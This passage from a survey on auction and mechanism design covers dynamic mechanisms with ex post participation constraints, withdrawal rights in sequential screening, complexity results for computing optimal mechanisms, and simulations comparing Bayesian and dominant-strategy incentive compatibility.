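### Participation judged day by day

Ashlagi and colleagues require that a truthful buyer does not lose on any day. If $x_i$ is the chance of getting day $i$'s item and $p_i$ the payment, both of which depend on all reports up to that day, the condition is

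$$v_i x_i - p_i \ge 0 \quad \text{for every day } i \text{ and every history of values.}$$

On each day, telling the truth must be the buyer's best choice, given what it expects from later days. This is a form of BIC in which the expectation is over the buyer's own future values instead of the other bidders' types.

A weaker version of ex post IR adds up the buyer's gains and losses over all days and requires only that the total is never negative. *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2016) proves that the seller gains nothing from weakening the constraint in this way. Suppose the airline charged the high type 2.5 this week and nothing next week. The traveller would lose 0.5 this week but always gain overall. Moving 0.5 of the payment to next week removes the temporary loss without changing the total. In general, the seller can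 charge the buyer its full reported value every day and settle the difference on the last day.

All of this assumes the seller keeps its promises. After a report of 2, the airline would rather charge 1 next week than the promised 0.5. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the parties cannot enforce contracts about the future, the revelation principle fails, and the best randomized mechanism needs several rounds of communication on the first day.

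### Carrying one number forward

A report today affects the terms on every later day, which makes the incentive constraints hard to handle. Ashlagi and colleagues simplify them with a change of variables. Let $U_i$ be the utility that the buyer expects from all days after day $i$, given its reports so far, and define the adjusted payment $\hat p_i = p_i - U_i$. A truthful report then has to maximize $v_i x_i - \hat p_i$, which is the ordinary incentive constraint for a single sale. Expected revenue becomes

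$$E\Big[\hat p_1 + \sum_{i \ge 2} v_i x_i\Big],$$

so the seller in effect collects the full value of every item it sells after the first day. With interim IR alone, it would simply sell all of them. The daily participation constraint prevents this, because it becomes

$$v_i x_i - \hat p_i \ge U_i.$$

The buyer's utility from today onwards must be at least what the buyer expects from tomorrow onwards. If the seller has promised the buyer little utility from today onwards, the seller cannot sell on any terms it likes tomorrow, because a generous sale would give the buyer more than that.

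In the flight example, let $g(u)$ be the most value that next week's flight can create if the traveller's expected utility from it is $u$. A price of 2 creates a value of 1 on average and leaves the traveller nothing, while a price of 1 creates 1.5 and leaves 0.5. Lotteries between the two prices give $g(u) = 1 + u$ up to $u = 0.5$, and $g(u) = 1.5$ beyond that. Suppose the low type gets this week's flight with probability $x$ and has no utility overall. The airline then earns $x + 1$ from the low type. The high type could gain $x$ by imitating the low type, so the airline earns at most $2 + g(x) - x$ from the high type. The average of these amounts rises with $x$ until $x = 0.5$ and then stays at 2.25. Leaving the low type some utility would not help, so 2.25 is the maximum.

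With more days, the seller computes such a function for the last day, uses it to compute the one for the day before, and so on back to the first. To run the mechanism, the seller has to remember only the utility promised to the buyer, not the whole history of reports. There is an optimal mechanism that charges the full value of whatever the buyer receives on every day except possibly the last. When values are independent across days and take finitely many levels, this method approximates the optimal revenue to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. The characterization also extends to several bidders.

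Mirrokni and colleagues reach a similar result with a *bank account*. Each day the seller withdraws money from the buyer's balance, sells the day's items on terms that depend on the balance, and credits some of the buyer's gain to the account. A larger balance means a larger withdrawal but also better terms. These effects cancel out on average, so the buyer has no reason to manipulate its balance. Some bank account mechanism always maximizes revenue, even with several items a day. *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers* (2018) states the same result for several buyers.

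Simple promises capture much of the gain. Ashlagi and colleagues choose between two mechanisms by coin toss and guarantee at least half the optimal revenue. One mechanism charges the best fixed price each day. The other bases each day's chance of a sale only on the utility promised to the buyer, not on that day's report. But promises have to accumulate over time. If sales continue forever and the terms depend only on today's and yesterday's reports, the seller earns no more than with fixed prices.

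### How large the gain can be

Linking the two flights raises revenue by only 12.5%, but Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the ratio of linked to separate revenue has no upper limit. Ashlagi and colleagues give a version of this result that uses the equal-revenue distributions from the discussion of correlated values. The first item's value ranges from 1 to $n$ with a mean of $1 + \ln n$, and the second's ranges from 1 to $e^n$ with a mean of $1 + n$. Each item earns 1 when sold separately, at any price in its range.

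Suppose instead that the buyer reports a value $b$, pays $b$ for the first item, and later gets the second item free with probability $b/(n+1)$. That chance is worth $b$, so a buyer with value $v_1$ expects $v_1 - b + b = v_1$ from any report and has no reason to lie. The seller earns the first item's full value, which is $1 + \ln n$ on average.

The seller can earn 1 more by adapting a mechanism from Mirrokni and colleagues, which offers the second item at a price that falls as $b$ rises, here $e^{n+1-b}$. No mechanism with ex post IR earns more, because the first day's payment cannot exceed the first item's value and the second day's sale earns at most 1. For $n = 10$, the revenues are as follows.

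| Mechanism | Revenue |
|---|---|
| Separate prices | 2.0 |
| Second item free, by lottery | 3.3 |
| Best under ex post IR | 4.3 |
| Best under interim IR | 12.0 |

By making promises, the seller recovers only part of the revenue lost to the ban on upfront fees. As $n$ grows, the ratio of the best ex post IR revenue to the revenue from separate sales grows without bound, and so does the ratio of the best interim IR revenue to the best ex post IR revenue. The first ratio grows very slowly, however. Even at $n = 10$ the second item must occasionally be worth 22,000, and a tenfold gain over separate sales would need $n$ to be about 66 million.

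### A linear program over histories

These methods assume that the seller's actions do not affect the buyer's future values. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, drop this assumption and extend the static linear program to a single agent who reports repeatedly. In one of their examples, a company sets a research group's pay and staffing each year based on the group's own progress reports. The agent's type, here called the state $s$, can change from one period to the next in a way that depends on the mechanism's action $a$.

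The mechanism may respond to the whole history $h$ of reported states and actions. If the unknowns were the probabilities of each action given the history, the program would have to multiply one day's unknowns by the next day's. Zhang and Conitzer avoid this by letting $x(h,s,a)$ be the probability, judged from the start, that the mechanism reaches state $s$ after history $h$ and then takes action $a$. The payment $y(h,s)$ is also multiplied by the probability of getting there. *Flow constraints* tie the days together:

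$$z(h,s) = \sum_a x(h,s,a), \qquad z(h{+}(s,a),\,s') = P(s' \mid s,a)\; x(h,s,a),$$

where $z(h,s)$ is the probability of reaching $s$ after $h$, and $P$ gives the known odds of the next state. *Utility constraints* add up what the agent expects from each point onwards.

The program only compares honesty with a single lie followed by honest reports, although an agent could plan a series of lies. This is enough because, if no single lie benefits the agent, it can replace the last lie in any plan with the truth without losing anything, then the one before it, and so on. The argument requires honesty to be optimal even after an earlier lie, when the agent's true state may be one that could not have followed its previous report. The program gives such transitions a placeholder probability of 1 so that the incentive constraints cover them, but leaves them out of the objective.

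Zhang and Conitzer offer two participation constraints. "Overall IR" is ex ante IR. "Dynamic IR" requires that the agent never expects to gain by leaving, at any history and state. It is weaker than ex post IR, because money already paid no longer counts. The airline's upfront fee of 1.5 satisfies it, since a traveller who has paid the fee has no reason to give up the flight. A designer who wants daily ex post IR can add one more linear inequality for each history and state,

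$$\sum_a v(s,a)\,x(h,s,a) - y(h,s) \ge 0,$$

where $v(s,a)$ is the agent's value for the action on that day.

The program has polynomial size if the number of days is fixed, but it grows exponentially with that number. With two states and two actions, there are 1,364 unknowns $x(h,s,a)$ for five days, 1.4 million for ten and about 1.5 trillion for twenty. An efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist in general, because Zhang and Conitzer prove that when the number of days can grow, guaranteeing any fraction of the optimum above 7/8 is NP-hard. If the agent cares only about the current day, computing time grows in proportion to the number of days, because the optimal mechanism needs only the date, the previous state and action, and the current report.

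As with static mechanisms, allowing lotteries makes the best mechanism easier to compute. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of buyers and days, a polynomial-size linear program finds the best randomized auction. Finding the best deterministic auction is NP-hard even with one buyer and two days if the buyer's two values are correlated, but takes polynomial time if they are independent.

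Zhang and Conitzer also ran their program on random problems without payments. They compared the optimal mechanism with a naive policy that assumes honest reports, and measured both against what the designer could achieve with an honest agent. With two states and two actions, and an agent whose interests were directly opposed to the designer's, the naive policy reached about 75% of that benchmark and the optimal mechanism about 95%. With more states and actions over two days, the naive policy fell below 20%, while the optimal mechanism still reached about 70%. Each figure is an average over only ten random problems. The experiments measure the value of taking incentives into account, but they do not measure the gain over a static mechanism or vary the participation constraint. The only result on the value of history is a worst-case theorem that a mechanism that ignores the past can achieve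 an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum.

### Withdrawal rights

Ex post IR is sometimes a legal requirement. A 2011 EU directive gave consumers who buy at a distance, for example online, two weeks to withdraw from the contract and get a full refund. Krähmer and Strausz (2014), in *Optimal Sales Contracts with Withdrawal Rights*, analyse this right in a model of *sequential screening*, which Courty and Li introduced in 2000. A seller offers a single item to a buyer who, when signing the contract, knows only how likely they are to value the item highly. The buyer learns the actual value later, perhaps by trying the item on.

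Without a withdrawal right, the seller offers a menu of option contracts, each with an upfront fee and a price at which the buyer can later choose to buy. Optimistic buyers pay a higher fee for a lower price. Suppose the item costs the seller 0.25 and half the buyers are pessimists, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. The others are optimists, whose values are at most $\theta$ with probability $\theta^2$. The best menu charges optimists a fee of 0.339 and a price of 0.25, and pessimists a fee of 0.125 and a price of 0.5.

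A buyer with a withdrawal right would reclaim the fee whenever the item disappointed, so no fee can be positive. The seller could still offer different prices by paying buyers to accept the higher ones. But a contract with a higher price creates less value, and a buyer who chooses it must get at least as much utility as from the cheaper one, so the seller earns more by removing the higher-priced contract from the menu. This leaves only one price, the one a shop would charge customers who had already inspected the item, which is 0.651 in the example.

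| Per buyer | No withdrawal right | Withdrawal right |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit | 0.294 | 0.186 |
| Buyers' utility | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| Total | 0.336 | 0.270 |

Buyers gain less here than the seller loses, so total surplus falls. Krähmer and Strausz show that total surplus can rise or fall, and that even consumers can lose. If an optimist's value is instead at most $\theta$ with probability $\theta^{10}$, total surplus rises by about 0.005, because the single price is then lower than the price pessimists would otherwise face.

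The result can hold even when some fees are allowed. In the original example, if the seller may keep a fee of up to 0.061, the best contract is still a single price of 0.651, plus that fee. The limit stops mattering only at 0.339, the highest fee in the unrestricted menu. Krähmer and Strausz apply the same reasoning to employees who can resign without forfeiting a bond and to contractors who can escape losses through bankruptcy.

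### When screening early still pays

The argument for a single price covers only contracts without lotteries. Krähmer and Strausz extend it to lotteries under a condition on the value distributions, which holds, for example, when every type's density rises with the value. Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2017), in *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for a single price to be optimal. When this condition fails, the seller gains by offering the low type a lottery.

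For example, suppose the item costs nothing to supply and half of the buyers know from the start that they value it at 1. The rest will value it at 4 or 6 with equal probability but don't yet know which. The best single price is 4, which earns an average of 2 per buyer. The seller can instead let buyers choose between two contracts before they learn their values. The first offers the item at a price of 4, and the second gives a one-in-four chance of getting it for 1. High-value buyers expect a utility of 1 from either contract, so they are willing to choose the first. Low-value buyers choose the second, and average revenue rises to 2.125. Nobody pays more than the item is worth to them. Buyers have to choose before they learn their values, because one who already knew that the item was worth 4 to them would choose the second contract.

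If the low type's value is 3 instead of 1, a single price of 3 earns 3, while offering the best lottery that keeps the high type paying 4 earns only 2.75 in total. Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern for two types with exponentially distributed values. A single price is optimal when the types' average values are close, and sequential screening when they are far apart. The sequential contract makes the low type worse off and the high type better off than they would be if the seller knew the buyer's type. Their main application is online display advertising, where publishers often cannot charge upfront fees.

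*Information Design and Sequential Screening with Ex Post Participation Constraint* (Heumann, 2019) studies a seller who also controls what the buyer learns and when. In the optimal mechanism, the buyer gradually learns a rising lower bound on its value. Krähmer and Strausz note that their condition fails in this setting and that the best contract again uses lotteries and depends on the buyer's reports along the way.

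## Proofs about computing time

Stricter constraints can increase computing time as well as reduce revenue. In Conitzer's experiments, problems took much longer to solve under DSIC than under BIC, but this might only mean that nobody has found a faster algorithm. Under standard assumptions, complexity proofs can rule out fast algorithms for the worst cases. They show that banning lotteries, adding items and requiring DSIC can each make the problem hard.

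### Deterministic mechanisms and MINSAT

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in this class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. An *NP-hard* problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, whether or not its solutions are easy to check.

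Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether some deterministic mechanism satisfies the constraints and reaches a given objective value is NP-complete, even if only one agent reports a type and all its types are equally likely. Checking a solution is easy because a linear program can find suitable payments once the outcome for each type is fixed, so the difficulty lies in choosing the outcomes.

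Conitzer and Sandholm's proof for revenue starts from MINSAT, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The input is a list of clauses, such as "x or y" and "not-x or y", and the task is to decide whether some way of making each variable true or false satisfies at most $K$ of the clauses. They translate any such list into a revenue problem with the same answer.

Let $N$ be the number of variables plus the number of clauses. The agent has $N$ types, one for each variable and one for each clause. Each variable has two outcomes, "true" and "false", and each clause has one outcome of its own. A variable's type values either of its two outcomes at $N$ and everything else at 0. A clause's type values its own outcome and every variable outcome that would satisfy the clause at $N+1$, and everything else at 0.

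By IR, a variable's type pays at most $N$, and it pays nothing unless it gets one of its two outcomes. Giving it neither would cost the seller more than it could make up from the other types. The seller therefore has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable. A clause's type is willing to pay $N+1$ for its own outcome. But if the seller's choices satisfy the clause, some variable's type is getting an outcome that the clause's type also values at $N+1$, for a payment of at most $N$. The clause's type could imitate it, so IC limits the clause's payment to $N$ as well. If $U$ clauses are unsatisfied, the seller's best expected revenue is

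$$N + \frac{U}{N}.$$

Maximizing revenue therefore means satisfying as few clauses as possible, which is MINSAT.

With the two clauses above, $N$ is 4. No assignment leaves both clauses unsatisfied. Making x true and y false leaves only the second clause unsatisfied, so the four types pay 4, 4, 4 and 5, and revenue is 4.25, compared with a first-best of 4.5.

The seller can remove the difficulty with a lottery, offering the type for x a coin toss between "x is true" and "x is false" at a price of 4, and doing the same for y. These types are indifferent between their two outcomes, so they still pay 4. A clause's type values only one of the two outcomes, so its expected value from the coin toss is 2.5, which is below the price. It therefore no longer wants to imitate them. Both clause types then pay 5, and revenue reaches 4.5.

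With one reporting agent, DSIC is equivalent to BIC, and ex post IR to interim IR. A deterministic mechanism has no lottery, so requiring IR in every realization is also equivalent to interim IR. One reduction therefore proves hardness for every combination of these constraints. It also covers any larger fixed number of agents, because an algorithm for the larger problem could solve the one-agent problem after adding agents who have only one type and do not care about the outcome. So weakening the constraints does not remove the hardness for a designer who rules out lotteries.

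### Objectives that stay easy

Some objectives remain easy without lotteries, as the following table shows for a fixed number of agents.

| Objective | Payments allowed? | Finding the best deterministic mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare, with payments not counted as a loss | Yes | Easy |
| Welfare | No | NP-complete |
| Revenue, with IR | Yes | NP-complete |
| The designer's own ranking of outcomes, with IR | Yes | Easy |
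| The designer's own ranking of outcomes, with IR | No | NP-complete |
| Any objective that depends on types and outcomes | Yes | NP-complete |

VCG solves the first problem. In the fourth problem, the designer picks its favourite outcome and pays the agents enough to accept it. The hardness proof for welfare without payments needs a second person whose preferences are public, because a designer serving only one agent would give that agent its favourite outcome.

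The last row shows that payments do not always help. Its proof uses the *independent set* problem, which is to find a large set of points in a network with no links between them. Each point represents a type, and the designer wants to give each type its own outcome. Each type values its own outcome at 0 and its neighbours' outcomes at 1. If two neighbours both get their own outcomes, each would rather have the other's. A payment that deters one of them from lying makes lying more attractive to the other. The designer can therefore give the intended outcomes only to a set of types that contains no neighbours.

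Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asks how hard it is to compute a deterministic mechanism that maximizes welfare subject to DSIC, ex post IR and strong budget balance. VCG would solve the problem if budget balance were not required, and the problem would be NP-hard if payments were not allowed. The complexity of the problem as stated is unknown, even for two agents. Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem reduces the problem to choosing one price when a buyer and a seller have values that fill an interval, but the theorem does not cover settings with arbitrary outcomes and finite lists of types.

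### Replacing profiles with averages

Even with lotteries, the linear program has polynomial size only for a fixed number of agents, because there are $k^{nm}$ profiles for $n$ bidders and $m$ items with $k$ possible values per item. Five bidders, three items and four values give $4^{15}$, or about 1.07 billion profiles. Each profile needs 15 winning probabilities and 5 payments, so the program has about 21 billion unknowns. If values are independent, the seller can describe the same prior with 60 values and their probabilities.

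BIC and interim IR allow a much smaller program, because they depend on the other bidders only through averages. Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg (2011), in *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design*, optimize over these averages directly. They assume that types are independent across bidders and that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the value of item $j$ to bidder $i$ with type $\theta_i$, and let $f_i(\theta_i)$ be that type's probability. The unknowns are the type's average chance $\bar x_{ij}(\theta_i)$ of winning item $j$ and its average payment $\bar\pi_i(\theta_i)$. The program is

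$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & \sum_i \sum_{\theta_i} f_i(\theta_i)\,\bar\pi_i(\theta_i)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_j \theta_{ij}\,\bar x_{ij}(\theta_i) - \bar\pi_i(\theta_i) \ge \sum_j \theta_{ij}\,\bar x_{ij}(r_i) - \bar\pi_i(r_i) && \text{for all } i, \theta_i, r_i\\
& \sum_j \theta_{ij}\,\bar x_{ij}(\theta_i) - \bar\pi_i(\theta_i) \ge 0 && \text{for all } i, \theta_i\\
& \text{some allocation rule produces the averages } \bar x.
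\end{aligned}
$$

In the example, each bidder has $4^3 = 64$ types, so this leaves 1,280 unknowns, 20,480 BIC constraints and 320 IR constraints. The winning probabilities need a feasibility condition because the seller has only one copy of each item, but the payments don't, because the seller can charge each bidder its average payment.

### Border's condition

For a single item, choose any set $S_i$ of types for each bidder. The chance that a bidder with a chosen type wins cannot exceed the chance that such a bidder is present:

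$$\sum_i \sum_{\theta_i \in S_i} f_i(\theta_i)\,\bar x_i(\theta_i) \;\le\; 1 - \prod_i \Big(1 - \sum_{\theta_i \in S_i} f_i(\theta_i)\Big).$$

*Border's theorem* states that if this holds for every choice of sets, some allocation rule produces the averages. Border proved it in 1991 for bidders with identical distributions, and later work extended it to bidders with different distributions. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) derives it from a theorem about flows in networks. Probability flows from each profile to the types in it, and each type must receive enough to cover its promised chance of winning. If the network cannot carry the required flow, it has a bottleneck, and the types behind the bottleneck violate Border's condition.

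Cai and colleagues give an example with two bidders, each with a high or low type. The last column is explained below.

| Bidder and type | Probability of type | Promised chance of winning | Adjusted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1, high | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| Bidder 1, low | 7/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bidder 2, high | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bidder 2, low | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 |

These promises cannot all be kept, even though they use only 61/64 of the item on average. Bidder 2 always wins when it is high, so a high bidder 1 can win only when bidder 2 is low. That happens half the time, less than the promised 5/8. The promises violate Border's condition for the two high types, which are supposed to win with probability 37/64, although at least one of them is present with probability only 36/64.

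Checking every choice of sets is impossible in larger problems. The 320 types in the earlier example give about $2 \times 10^{96}$ choices for each item. Cai and colleagues prove that one check per type is enough. They multiply each promised chance by the probability that the same bidder has a type with an equal or lower promise to get the adjusted chances in the table. They then rank the types by adjusted chance and test the top type, the top two, and so on. Here the two high types come first, so the second test finds the violation. Ranking by the original promises would put bidder 2's low type above bidder 1's high type, and the tests would miss the violation.

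The ranking depends on the promises, which are the program's unknowns, so the designer cannot list the right inequalities in advance. Instead, the solver proposes a set of promises, the test returns a violated inequality if there is one, and the solver adds that inequality and tries again. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, needs only polynomially many rounds. With several items, the designer can run the test on each item separately, even though a bidder's chance of winning one item may depend on its values for the others.

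The solution also has a short description. For each item, the seller ranks all combinations of bidder and type and gives the item to the bidder in the highest-ranked combination present, or keeps it. A lottery over at most 321 such rankings per item reproduces the averages in the example. The computation takes time polynomial in the numbers of bidders, items and types per bidder.

The computed auction satisfies only BIC and interim IR, but rescaling its payments, as described earlier, gives IR in every realization with the same revenue. When types are independent and bidders have no budget limits, a seller who accepts BIC can therefore have ex post IR with almost no extra computing time.

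### Feasibility only on average

Many auctions have further restrictions, such as a limit on the total weight of the items sold. *Public projects, Boolean functions and the borders of Border's theorem* (2015) identifies a formal barrier to exact and computationally useful versions of Border's theorem beyond single-item settings. *Mechanism Design via the Interim Relaxation* (2024), by Bhawalkar, Mertzanidis and colleagues, avoids this barrier by requiring the averages to be feasible only in expectation. For one item, the expected number of copies sold must be at most one. The impossible promises in the table meet this weaker requirement because $61/64$ is less than 1.

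A mechanism then has to turn the relaxed solution, which it cannot carry out in full, into real allocations. It goes through the bidders one at a time and draws the items that the relaxed solution assigns to each bidder's reported type. It sometimes withholds an available item so that later bidders also have a fair chance of getting it. This procedure, called *online contention resolution*, can deliver every drawn item with the same fixed probability. If the mechanism scales down average payments by the same factor, both sides of every BIC and interim IR inequality shrink by that factor, so the constraints still hold.

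These mechanisms give up some revenue. Bhawalkar and colleagues guarantee about 32% of the optimal revenue under a broad class of restrictions, including limits on the number of copies of each item and the number of items per bidder. With a limit on total weight, the guarantee is 10%. The best earlier guarantee for a mechanism that approaches bidders one at a time was 1/70, or about 1.4%, and it required item values to be independent.

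### Why DSIC resists the compression

A program that records only averages cannot check DSIC. In an earlier example, two allocation rules gave every type the same average chance of winning, but only one could satisfy DSIC. For a single item this does not matter, because every BIC auction has a DSIC equivalent when values are independent. With two items, the best DSIC auction can earn less than the best BIC auction, so the designer has to solve a different problem.

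In *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) study bidders who draw all their values independently from one distribution and value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. They prove that with two items, a computer can find the best revenue under BIC in polynomial time, but finding it under DSIC and ex post IR is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

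In the proof, bidders compete for a supply of two items. Some want only the first item and others only the second, and each takes an amount that depends on its type. A bidder who wants both is limited by whichever item is scarcer. Which item is scarcer changes when the two groups take equal amounts, and the optimal revenue depends on how many type profiles produce a tie. Counting these profiles is as hard as counting how many subsets of a list of numbers add up to a given target.

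The hardness comes from DSIC, not from ex post IR. In this setting, the correction described earlier for DSIC auctions turns interim IR into ex post IR without changing revenue, so weakening only the participation constraint to interim IR would not make the problem easier.

An optimal DSIC auction can be computed in polynomial time by exploiting the symmetry if any two of the numbers of bidders, items and possible values are fixed. With only two possible values, Liu and colleagues give an explicit optimal auction without lotteries for any number of bidders and items. If someone values an item highly, it sells at the high price. The remaining items go together to the bidder with the most items that only they value highly, if that bidder's virtual value for the remaining items is positive. With two bidders, two items and equally likely values of 1 and 2, a bidder whose rival reports two low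 values can buy either item for 2 or both for 3. The auction earns 3.125, which matches Yao's result.

When types are correlated across bidders, rescaling payments no longer works, so ex post IR is a separate obstacle. Minooei and Swamy (2013), in *Near-Optimal and Robust Mechanism Design for Covering Problems with Correlated Players*, study a buyer purchasing from several sellers. They write that the earlier compression relies on BIC and interim IR, and leave open whether a similarly compact method exists for more robust constraints. Their algorithms take time polynomial in the number of type profiles with positive probability, which can be far larger than the number of types per seller.

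### Two correlated bidders or three

If the input lists every possible profile and its probability, the number of profiles is no longer an obstacle in itself. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos (2010), in *Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Priors*, study single-item auctions with this kind of input. They require DSIC and ex post IR, and they rule out lotteries and payments to bidders. The best auction can be found in polynomial time with two bidders, but finding it is NP-hard with three.

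Their method weights each possible sale by the revenue gained from extending sales to that value while the rival's report stays the same. In the earlier example, two bidders value a painting at 1/2 or 1, and their values match with probability 2/3. Against a low rival, a price of 1 earns 1/6 from bidder 1 and a price of 1/2 earns 1/4, so selling to a low bidder 1 has a weight of 1/12. Against a high rival, lowering the price would reduce revenue, so the weight is zero.

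| Bidder 1's value, bidder 2's value | Weight if bidder 1 wins | Weight if bidder 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Low, high | 0 | 1/6 |
| High, low | 1/6 | 0 |
| High, high | 1/3 | 1/3 |

DSIC means that a bidder who wins at some value must also win at any higher value against the same report from the other bidder. Two sales therefore conflict if this rule would give the painting to both bidders at some profile. The seller wants the set of sales with the greatest total weight and no conflicts, which is a weighted independent set problem. Here the best set has weight $\tfrac1{12} + \tfrac16 + \tfrac16 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac34$, the optimal revenue found earlier.

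With two bidders, every conflict is between a sale to bidder 1 and a sale to bidder 2. This two-sided structure lets a network-flow algorithm solve the independent set problem in time at most proportional to the cube of the number of profiles. The structure no longer holds with a third bidder. Papadimitriou and Pierrakos encode logical clauses in the conflicts between three bidders to prove that even getting within about 0.05% of the optimum is NP-hard. They also give an algorithm that guarantees two thirds of the optimum.

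The problem becomes easy again when lotteries are allowed, since a linear program of polynomial size finds the best randomized auction for any number of bidders. Dobzinski and colleagues give a second proof of the two-bidder result by solving such a program and then converting the randomized auction into a deterministic one using their method, described earlier.

### One bidder and many items

A single bidder who values each of 40 items at one of two levels has about 1.1 trillion possible types, although the seller can describe the prior with 80 values and their probabilities. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Optimal Mechanism Design* that finding the best mechanism in such cases is #P-hard, even when the values are independent and the mechanism may use lotteries. Indirect mechanisms do not avoid the problem, because under standard assumptions no efficient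 method can both find an optimal auction of any format and carry it out, when the bidder's own calculations count toward the running time. The result holds for every version of IC and IR, since with one bidder there are no rivals to average over.

Even with two items, the optimal menu can require a lottery. Suppose the first item is worth 1 or 2 to the buyer and the second is worth 1 or 3, with all combinations equally likely. The optimal mechanism offers both items for 4, or the first item plus a half chance of the second for a total of 2.5. Its expected revenue is 2.625, compared with 2.5 for the best menu without lotteries.

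The optimal mechanism can be hard to find even when it is simple. Liu and colleagues construct problems with one bidder and identically distributed items in which the best mechanism sells everything as one bundle, at one of two known prices. Deciding which price is better is still #P-hard, because the answer depends on how many types would buy at the higher price.

These proofs concern exact optimization. When a bidder's values for the items are independent and a bundle is worth their sum, a seller can use simple prices that guarantee a fixed share of the optimal revenue. Without these assumptions, even a fixed share can be impossible to guarantee in polynomial time. *Understanding Incentives* (Cai, Daskalakis and Weinberg, 2013) considers a single bidder for whom each extra item adds less value the more items the bidder already has. It proves that, under standard complexity assumptions,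 no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee revenue within any polynomial factor of the optimum.

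## Simulations on random and estimated distributions

Hardness proofs and worst-case ratios concern the problems where a constraint does the most harm. To estimate its effect on more ordinary problems, researchers draw many priors at random, solve the linear program for each and average the results. Michael Albert, Vincent Conitzer and several co-authors ran a series of such experiments for correlated values. Each experiment has a single bidder, and a signal replaces the other bidders' reports. The seller observes the signal after the bidder reports its type, and payments can depend on the signal. For example, a search engine that sells an advertisement can later count the clicks on it.

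### One bet for everyone or one for each type

In *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation*, Albert and colleagues assume interim IR and compare DSIC, which they call ex post IC, with BIC. To collect the whole first-best, the seller must always sell the item and leave every type an expected utility of zero. Under DSIC, all reports must then cost the same at each signal, because otherwise the bidder would pick the cheapest. The seller can therefore offer only one bet, a payment $m(\omega)$ for each signal $\omega$, and it must satisfy

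$$\sum_\omega \gamma(\omega \mid \theta)\, m(\omega) = v(\theta) \quad \text{for every type } \theta.$$

A type's value must be a linear function of its beliefs about the signal. Crémer and McLean's full-rank condition guarantees this for any values, but some values can meet this requirement without full rank.

Under BIC, each type can have its own bet. On average, the bet must cost that type exactly its value and every other type at least their own value. Such bets exist if and only if some concave function of beliefs equals $v(\theta)$ at every type's beliefs. Albert and colleagues state this condition using a convex function equal to $-v(\theta)$. The condition requires that if one type's beliefs are a weighted average of other types' beliefs, its value is at least the same weighted average of their values.

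Their example has three types and two signals.

| Type | Probability | Value | Chance of signal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

If A and C each pay 1 under a single bet, B also pays 1 on average, so under DSIC the seller can do no better than a fixed price of 1. Under BIC, the seller can offer two bets, one that charges 3 after signal 1 and 1 after signal 2, and another that does the reverse. A and C each choose the bet that costs them 1, and B expects to pay 2 either way. Revenue rises from 1 to 1.2, which is the first-best.

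These bets violate ex post IR, because B pays 3 half the time for an item worth 2. If ex post IR has to hold at every signal, even one that a type considers impossible, the seller can still refuse to sell to a bidder who reports A when signal 1 appears. B could then imitate A and get the item half the time at a price of 1, for an expected gain of 1/2. The seller can therefore charge B 1.5, and revenue is 1.1. In this example, ex post IR reduces revenue by 0.1 under BIC and does not reduce it under DSIC.

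### The worst case and the average

Albert and colleagues also prove that, with $T$ types, a seller can earn at least $(T+1)/4$ times as much under BIC as under DSIC. In their construction, type $\theta$ has value $2^\theta$ and probability $2^{-\theta}$, except that the highest type has twice that probability. The first-best revenue is $T+1$. There are two signals, one of which is certain for the highest type and very unlikely for all the others. Under DSIC, the seller charges $2^T$ after that signal and 2 otherwise, which earns about 2 from the highest type and about 2 from the rest, for a total of less than 4. Under BIC, the seller can use tiny differences in the types' chances of the rare signal to give each type its own bet and collect the full first-best revenue.

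The bets in this construction are extreme. With seven types, the highest value is 128 and BIC earns twice as much as DSIC, but the lowest type's bet must include a charge of more than 2 billion after the rare signal. The lowest type never sees that signal. The charge must be this large to deter the next type, which sees the signal less than once in a billion times.

To test less contrived problems, Albert and colleagues generated random priors with 30 types. For each prior, they drew 1,500 pairs of numbers between 0 and 1 and adjusted the second number in each pair to reach a target correlation. They sorted the pairs into a grid of types and signals and used each cell's share of the pairs as its probability. They averaged the results over 100 priors for each setting.

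With a correlation of 0.1, BIC revenue was indistinguishable from the first-best once there were 10 signals. DSIC revenue stayed significantly lower until there were 30 signals, as many as there were types. With five signals, BIC earned significantly more than DSIC at every correlation, although both came close to the first-best as the correlation approached 1.

Albert and colleagues show the average gaps only in graphs, but the set-up limits how large they can be. Values are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the best fixed price earns about 52% of the first-best. DSIC earns at least that much, so BIC can earn at most about 1.9 times as much as DSIC. With 30 types, the theorem's construction gives a ratio of more than 7.7, largely because it uses a different distribution of values. Under that distribution, a fixed price earns only 2 out of a possible 31, or 6%, which leaves far more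 room for BIC to improve on it.

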